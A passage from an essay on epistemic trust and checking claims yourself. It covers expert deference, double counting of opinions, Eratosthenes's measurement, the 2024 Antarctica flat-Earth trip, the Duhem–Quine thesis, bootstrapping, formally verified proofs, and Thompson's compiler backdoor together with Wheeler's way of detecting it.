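Pr(true | argument and expert's opinion) = Pr(true | argument)

He compares this to a lawn sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change it.

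The equation holds exactly only when you know everything behind the expert's opinion and can judge it as well as the expert can. Yudkowsky admits that this never fully happens in practice. An expert is more likely than you to know of evidence against the argument, and may judge some of its steps by an intuition that took thirty years to develop. The student's minimum wage argument fails the first condition, because it seems complete only to someone who doesn't know what it leaves out.

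People come closest to meeting the condition in mathematics, where a proof contains everything needed to check it. Yudkowsky found a small mistake in a book by E. T. Jaynes, a great authority on probability, and didn't have to defer to him because anyone could check the algebra. Many points about a single document can be settled in the same way. Once someone shows that a spreadsheet on deworming counted children at risk of a symptom as if they all had it, the author's reputation no longer matters to that point, though it still matters to whether deworming is worthwhile, which depends on evidence outside the spreadsheet.

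Grundmann describes the case where an expert has considered everything you have and judged it better, so your opinion adds nothing to hers. Yudkowsky describes the other extreme, where you have considered everything the expert has and judged it equally well, so you learn nothing more from her opinion. An investigator who can keep up with the experts on one narrow point is close to Yudkowsky's case on that point, but usually close to Grundmann's on the larger question.

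### Reporting your impression separately

An investigator who defers to the experts can still tell other people what the evidence seemed to show. Lewis distinguishes how likely a claim seems "by my lights" from how likely it is "all things considered". Commenters on his essay preferred the word *impression* for the first, and traced the distinction to a 2008 blog post by Hal Finney. Your impression comes only from evidence and arguments you have examined yourself, while your all-things-considered view also depends on what others think. The beginner might say, "My impression is that the experts are wrong, but all things considered, I think there's an 89% chance they're right."

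Keeping the two apart prevents double counting. Suppose Adam says 80% and Beatrice's impression is 40%, but she averages the two and announces 60%. Then Charlie, whose impression is also 40%, averages his own view with the two he has heard:

(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.6

The average of the three impressions is only about 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's impression one and a half times, because half of Beatrice's announced figure came from Adam.

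The problem gets worse as more people join. If each new person has an impression of 40% and does what Charlie did, they will all announce 60%. After ten people, the average impression is 44%, but nobody has announced less than 60%. Because Adam spoke first, his opinion has outweighed the other nine.

One commenter simulated a milder version, in which people guess a cow's weight one after another and partly copy the running average. Individual guesses were generally most accurate when the average counted for about 78% of each guess. But the more people copied, the more slowly the group approached the cow's true weight.

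Lewis thinks the impression is usually the more helpful figure to publish, because readers can combine it with other people's. Another commenter would rather see both. Publishing both seems wiser, since a reader who sees only a bold impression may take it for advice. The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, separates the two. He tries to reach his own conclusions about the economy without regard to the consensus, but says a dictator should carry out the consensus policy, even if he were the dictator.

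### When does a contrary finding deserve weight?

Without a measured error rate, an investigator has to look for signs that a finding is unlikely to be a false alarm. One good sign is that experts have seen the objection and couldn't answer it, since they are the people most likely to spot a mistake in it. But experts also ignore bad objections, and mathematicians, for example, don't reply to everyone who claims to have divided an angle into three equal parts. Lewis adds that the answer may already be in print, or the point may be too weak to bother with. Silence is therefore poor evidence that an objection is right. Detailed replies from several experts that still miss the point are better evidence, and the evidence is much stronger if experts change their minds, as the scholars behind the deworming estimate did when they confirmed its main errors. Lewis suggests predicting how much experts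 would change their views if they saw your evidence, and then showing it to them. If they change them much less than you predicted, you have probably overrated the evidence.

A finding also deserves more weight if it takes little specialist skill to check. Jack Lawrence only had to count deaths in a data file. But some questions only look easy. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant chooses a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. According to Grundmann, about 85% of people stay with their first choice, because the two closed doors seem equally good. But switching wins whenever the first choice was wrong, which is two times out of three. Many laypeople could therefore be sure that mathematicians had made an elementary mistake, and be wrong. The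 best protection is a second method that doesn't rely on the same intuition, such as playing the game fifty times with three cards.

The third sign is that the experts' incentives would explain their mistake, as when a field's funding depends on one answer. This sign is the easiest to abuse, because almost every field has some incentive that a critic could blame. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of his book, that a sloppy thinker will "detect inadequacy every time" they look for it, even in physicists' work on the Higgs boson. Lewis points out that amateurs may share the experts' biases while lacking their knowledge. Even a drug company that only wants favourable results can get them more easily if the drug works, so its research can still be better evidence than an outsider's guess.

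Bad incentives make it more likely that the experts were wrong to begin with, but they don't make the investigator more accurate. Suppose they raise the chance of expert error from 5% to 20%. If the careful investigator then contradicts the experts, the chance that the experts are right falls to about 10%, but if the beginner contradicts them, it is still 63%. A beginner who correctly identifies a field's bad incentives should therefore still side with its experts.

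## Can anything be checked without trusting anyone?

GiveWell spent years researching bednets and still had to take a lot on other people's word. It might take less trust to answer a simpler question, such as the shape of the Earth. Greek thinkers worked that out more than two thousand years ago, and anyone can repeat some of their observations.

### Two shadows and a distance

Eratosthenes, who ran the library at Alexandria in the third century BCE, made the most famous early measurement of the Earth's size. His own account is lost, so Carman and Evans, in *The Two Earths of Eratosthenes*, start from a summary by Cleomedes, who wrote an astronomy textbook some centuries later. The method works like this:

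1. At noon on the summer solstice, an upright pointer in Syene, now Aswan, casts no shadow, because the Sun is directly overhead.
2. At the same moment in Alexandria, further north, the pointer of a bowl-shaped sundial casts a shadow that covers 1/50 of a circle, or 7.2°.
3. Lines running straight down from the two pointers meet at the Earth's centre. If the Sun's rays are parallel, the angle between these lines is also 7.2°.
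4. The distance between the cities is therefore 1/50 of the Earth's circumference. It is 5,000 stades, so the circumference is 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stades.

Cleomedes lists his assumptions openly, in a translation that the blogger Roger Pearse reproduces. Two of them are theorems of geometry, which readers can prove for themselves. He also assumes that the two cities lie on the same north–south line. The other assumptions are harder to check from Alexandria:

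- The distance has to be right. If the cities were really 10% further apart, the Earth would be 10% bigger. According to the blog Kiwi Hellenist (2023), Eratosthenes also put the next stretch of the Nile, from Syene to Meroë, at 5,000 stades, which suggests that he was using round numbers.
- Unless Eratosthenes went to Syene at midsummer, someone had to tell him about the missing shadow. Cleomedes adds that shadows disappear throughout an area 300 stades across. An honest witness could therefore have been up to 150 stades from the right spot, which is 3% of the distance.
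- The rays have to be parallel. If the Sun were close, its rays would spread out, and this would account for part of the shadow in Alexandria. Many ancient writers give his result as 252,000 stades, and Carman and Evans show that this figure follows from a distance to the Sun that ancient sources attribute to him. If they are right, he tested this assumption and found that it changed his answer by less than 1%.
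- The Earth has to be round. As Kiwi Hellenist points out, Eratosthenes already knew this from work done about 150 years earlier. He was measuring a ball, and his two shadows don't show that it is one.

Modern readers have to trust even more people. Nobody is sure how long Eratosthenes's stade was. Kiwi Hellenist converts his 252,000 stades to about 46,620 km, 16% too much. A University of Nevada, Las Vegas page uses a shorter stade and gets about 39,700 km, within 1% of the true figure. Pearse mentions that the *Oxford Classical Dictionary* calls Cleomedes's account of the measurement "mostly fictitious".

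The same shadows would also fit a flat Earth with a nearby Sun, as Do the Math's *A Theory Gone Flat* (2025) shows. The two cities are roughly 800 km apart from north to south, so the Sun would have to be at a height of about:

800 km ÷ tan 7.2° ≈ 6,330 km

This is almost exactly the Earth's radius, because for small angles the two calculations are nearly the same. Measuring from a more distant place can show whether the Earth is round or flat. At noon on an equinox, the Sun is overhead at the equator. In Oslo, about 6,670 km to the north, it should be 60° away from overhead if the Earth is round and the Sun is far away, but only about 46° if the Earth is flat and the Sun is 6,370 km up.

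Sunsets are even easier to check. Flat-Earthers usually say that the Sun circles above a disc. At the height they propose, someone in Tennessee would still see it 22° above the horizon at midnight on an equinox. If the Sun were only about 50 km up, it would get close enough to the horizon to resemble a sunset, but wherever it passed overhead at noon, it would stay above 45° for little more than two minutes.

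A person needs almost no trust to see a sunset, but the argument also requires them to know that it is still daytime somewhere else. If it were not, the Sun could be dropping below the edge of the disc and leaving the whole Earth dark. Most people know about time zones because they have travelled or phoned someone abroad. This means relying on airlines, phone companies and friends, though it is very hard to see how all of them could be wrong.

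### The midnight sun

On the usual flat-Earth map, the North Pole is at the centre of the disc and Antarctica is a wall of ice around its rim. A Sun that circles above the disc should therefore disappear from Antarctica every night. On a round, tilted Earth, the Sun should stay up all day and night in Antarctica in midsummer.

In December 2024, Will Duffy, a pastor from Colorado, brought four flat-Earthers and four people who accept the globe to Union Glacier in Antarctica to see which group was right. Before the trip, Duffy promised to concede that the Earth was flat if the Sun wasn't visible for 24 hours, according to IFLScience. Baptist News Global quotes Jeran Campanella, who ran a popular flat-Earth YouTube channel, as saying the trip would settle things "as long as there's not cloud cover the whole time". Another flat-Earther, Lisbeth Acosta, said a 24-hour Sun would make her reconsider.

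The sky was clear and the Sun didn't set. Campanella admitted he had been wrong about the Sun and said the usual flat-Earth map no longer worked, but he didn't rule out some other flat-Earth model. Acosta accepted the midnight sun too, but said it didn't prove the Earth was a globe. Austin Whitsitt, another YouTuber, agreed that the Sun was doing what the other side had predicted but, according to ScienceAlert, called the result "a singular data point" that neither refuted a flat Earth nor proved a round one.

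People at home were harder to convince. Many believers said that the trip was staged or manipulated, according to The Post's *Flat Earthers admit defeat after Antarctica trip proves them wrong* (2024). Duffy had tried to answer such objections in advance or as they came in:

- Some people had predicted that he would show an old recording, so he broadcast live and replied to viewers' comments.
- One person claimed that somebody had manipulated Antarctica's time zones, so the team filmed at midnight by the clock in Ushuaia, Argentina.
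- To show that they were looking at the real Sun, the team compared the positions of its sunspots with what people saw elsewhere.
- Others suspected that the flat-Earthers weren't in Antarctica at all. Whitsitt replied that they had watched several compasses during the flight and had headed south for four hours.

Some viewers still said that it was all computer graphics, and asked the team to throw some snow.

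Those viewers were at a disadvantage because they had to rely on testimony about something the travellers could see. Suppose a viewer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the Earth is round. If it is round, the broadcast will show a midnight sun. If it is flat, the broadcast will show one only if somebody fakes it. A viewer who puts the chance of such a fake at 1% should become about 92% sure that the Earth is round. One who puts it at 50% should only reach 18%. The second viewer updates correctly but badly overestimates how easy it is to fake a live broadcast with hostile witnesses.

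Campanella's word should have counted for a lot, because he was admitting a mistake to people who had followed him for believing the opposite. He expected other flat-Earthers to call him a shill for it.

### Why a failed prediction doesn't settle everything

Whitsitt's reply sounds like an evasion, but he was right about the logic. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a scientist can never test a hypothesis on its own, because a prediction always depends on other assumptions as well. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions and O is the predicted observation, then:

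- If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, O will happen.
- O doesn't happen.
- So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

The failed prediction alone doesn't show which of its assumptions was false. The flat-Earthers had assumed that the Earth is a disc, that the Sun follows a certain path above it, that light behaves normally, and that the cameras show what is there. Campanella rejected the disc map. Whitsitt hoped that a flat Earth could still have a 24-hour Sun in the south, and the doubters at home distrusted the cameras.

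Duhem was writing about physics, but in 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He argued that a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of their other beliefs, and that in principle even the laws of logic are open to revision.

Blaming another assumption is sometimes right. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, blamed an unknown planet, and calculated where it should be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later found a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and blamed another unknown planet. Nobody found that planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's theory.

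Le Verrier's two explanations looked equally good at first, but each gave astronomers something new to look for, and they found that one was right and the other wrong. A few of the flat-Earthers' excuses were testable too. Someone had warned Duffy that NASA would hide the Sun behind fake clouds, but the sky was clear. However, people can replace each failed excuse with another until they believe in conspirators who can fake anything. Every observation is then about as likely on a flat Earth as on a round one, so the likelihood ratio is always about 1 and no evidence can change their minds.

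Quine showed that people can always protect a belief, but not that doing so is always reasonable. Investigators can make it harder to protect a belief by accident if they write down beforehand which excuses they would accept. Campanella named one such excuse, cloud cover, in advance. Once the sky was clear, he had no named excuse left, which may have made it easier for him to admit that he was wrong.

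### Who taught you to check?

People also depend on others for the ability to check anything. Ballantyne and colleagues argue that in a literal sense, nobody can do their own research, just as nobody can drive their car on their own highway, since drivers need surveyors, engineers and construction crews. Researchers similarly need what Ballantyne and colleagues call *scaffolding*, meaning the teaching, tools, technology and institutions that turn a beginner into someone competent.

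Some of this support is obvious, such as textbooks, homework and an instructor who answers questions, but some is hard to notice. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by working alongside others and often can't put into words. A student who has spent months in a laboratory may sense that a reading looks wrong without being able to say why.

Eratosthenes also relied on other people's work, using their geometry and probably their distances. Carman and Evans think that earlier mathematicians must have done something similar. Aristotle had already reported an estimate of 400,000 stades for the Earth's circumference.

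But people can depend on a teacher to learn a skill and then use it without taking the teacher's word for the result. Someone who learned to read at school doesn't have to trust the school about what a newspaper says. A student who has learned geometry can go through a proof and see that it works, even if the teacher was incompetent. So the need to be taught doesn't show that every check relies on trusting someone.

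More worryingly, people may not be able to tell when their scaffolding is faulty. Ballantyne and colleagues suggest that someone who learns about a subject in order to humiliate opponents may become good at attacking other people's arguments without learning to test their own. This person would feel well prepared and win debates. They would need someone else to point out the gap, or a test they could fail, to discover it.

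### Can you check your own mind?

Even an investigator who could do without teachers, instruments and witnesses would have to trust their own eyes, memory and reasoning. C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody can show testimony in general is reliable without relying on testimony, and the philosopher William Alston made a similar point about the senses in the 1980s.

Suppose someone keeps a record to prove that their eyesight is reliable. Each time they seem to see something, such as a bus, they write down whether it was there. After a year, the record is almost perfect. But they know the bus was there only because they saw it. Touching it would help, but then they would be relying on touch, and they would need memory and reasoning to compare what they felt with what they saw.

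Alston called such arguments *epistemically circular* because the person has to rely on their eyesight to get the premises. They aren't circular in the ordinary sense, since "my eyesight is reliable" isn't itself a premise. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the person's eyesight really was reliable. But he saw that it doesn't help to tell good sources from bad ones, because a fortune-teller could check a crystal ball against itself and get an equally perfect record.

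Jonathan Vogel described a similar case in 2000, which philosophers call the *bootstrapping* problem. Roxanne believes her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time she looks at it, she reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right this time.

After doing this many times, Roxanne concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, since a gauge stuck on "full" would have passed as well. This is a problem for any theory that says people can gain knowledge from a reliable source before they know it is reliable. On such a theory, if the gauge works, Roxanne knows each of her premises, and it is hard to explain why she can't know the conclusion.

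A good test must be one the gauge could fail. If the tank holds 50 litres and the gauge reads "half", Roxanne can fill the tank and see whether it takes about 25 litres. She still has to trust the pump's meter and the inspectors who test such meters, but this would probably expose a broken gauge. People make Roxanne's mistake with sources too. Someone who concludes that a website is always right by checking it against what they learned there hasn't tested it.

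People can test their own faculties in the same piecemeal way. They can compare their memory of a holiday with a diary, or find out from a set of coloured plates that they can't tell red from green. But they can't test all their faculties at once. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, points out that to follow any proof, a person must be able to see that a step is valid and hold the steps in short-term memory. An argument that these abilities are reliable would have to use them. Descartes ran into this problem when he argued that God guarantees the truth of our clearest ideas, since he relied on those ideas to prove that God exists.

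Richard Foley responds, in his 2001 book on intellectual trust, that people should use their faculties to examine their own beliefs and methods as critically as they can. If the beliefs survive, it is rational to hold them, even though they could still be false. Fricker largely agrees, because nobody can form beliefs without using their faculties, so it can't be wrong to use them. But she thinks Foley worries too little about what happens if people find that their methods are poor.

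Dormandy (2020) argues in *Epistemic Self-Trust* that accounts like these leave out the trust people place in themselves as people, who can do a careful job or let themselves down. Linda Zagzebski compares trusting your faculties to trusting your car, but unlike a car, people decide where to go: which evidence to look for, whether to read the study that might prove them wrong, and when to stop.

An investigator can avoid some of this self-trust in a minimal-trust investigation. They have to rely on their own reasoning, but if they doubt their diligence, they can let someone else choose which claims to check or ask a critic to go through their notes.

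### From trusting yourself to trusting others

Foley also argues that people who trust themselves must give some trust to others. He offers two reasons:

- People got most of their beliefs from parents, teachers and others around them. If those people are unreliable, so are the beliefs they passed on.
- Humans have broadly similar minds. If yours generally works, other people's probably do too.

Foley concludes that trusting yourself but no one else would be inconsistent. He thinks you should treat another person's opinion as credible even if you know almost nothing about them, unless you have a reason for doubt.

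Fricker doubts that this follows. She accepts that nearly everyone is reliable about dull matters, such as whether they have a body. But people rarely tell each other such things, and on more interesting questions, their reliability depends on training, care and experience. The first reason also supports, at most, trusting people whose upbringing was similar to yours.

She also thinks that trust in yourself and trust in others rest on different grounds. Suppose you are running from a predator and can escape only over a rotten-looking bridge. You have to rely on it, but this doesn't commit you to crossing other rotten-looking bridges when you have a choice. Similarly, you have no choice about relying on your own mind, but you can refuse to rely on a stranger's.

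Fricker is right that Foley's argument does little to help us choose whom to believe. Patients trust a doctor for having medical training they lack, not for being like them. But Foley's first reason is still a good reply to someone who claims to trust only their own judgment. A flat-Earther who distrusts everyone else learned from other people what Antarctica is, what a compass does and how to read. If all of those people were unreliable, the flat-Earther would have reason to doubt their own judgment too.

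### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics seems to offer the best chance of checking something without trusting anyone, but some proofs are too long for people to check with confidence. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof relied on large computer calculations. After years of work, a team of referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it.

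Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check step by step, which he and his colleagues finished in 2014. Most of the work used a program called HOL Light. Its trusted core is about 400 lines long and accepts a step only if it follows from a few simple rules of logic. The rest of the software can be large and contain many mistakes, because the core should reject any false step. A sceptic can therefore read 400 lines of code instead of checking hundreds of pages of mathematics and all the calculations.

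The sceptic also has to check that the computer proved the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone mistakenly types in that n must be greater than 2 and less than 3, no whole number meets the condition, so the statement is trivially true. The computer will correctly accept a very short proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's theorem. Only a person who understands both the theorem and the computer's language can catch this, and they have to check every definition the statement uses.

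The core raises Alston's problem again. John Harrison, who created HOL Light, used it to verify a model of its own core. But Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved the consistency of a slightly weaker system, and used a slightly stronger system to prove the consistency of the original. These proofs might well have exposed a mistake in the core, but anyone who doubted the original system would have even more reason to doubt the stronger one.

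### A clean program that isn't clean

Reading those 400 lines isn't quite enough either, because a computer doesn't run the text that people read. Another program, a *compiler*, first translates this text, called source code, into instructions for the machine. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture how someone could exploit this:

1. He changed a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this.
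2. So he added a second change. Whenever the compiler translated a new copy of itself, it would insert both changes into the copy.
3. He translated this altered compiler once and installed the result.
4. He then removed both changes from the source code.

From then on, the source code of the login program and the compiler was clean, so a person could read every line and find nothing wrong. But anyone who used the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean code would get another compiler with both tricks in it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

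That is too pessimistic as practical advice, because David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect the trick using a second, unrelated compiler. The checker uses the second compiler to translate the first compiler's clean source code, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with anything, this final version should match the installed compiler bit for bit. If the installed compiler contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ, unless the second compiler contains a matching trick.

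The checker still has to trust that nobody has rigged two unrelated compilers in the same way, but that is a much weaker assumption than trusting that one particular compiler hasn't been rigged. A second compiler, like a second expert in Goldman's argument, is useful only if it is independent of the first. But the two compilers may run on the same make of chip, and Thompson warned that a trick hidden at that level would be almost impossible to detect.
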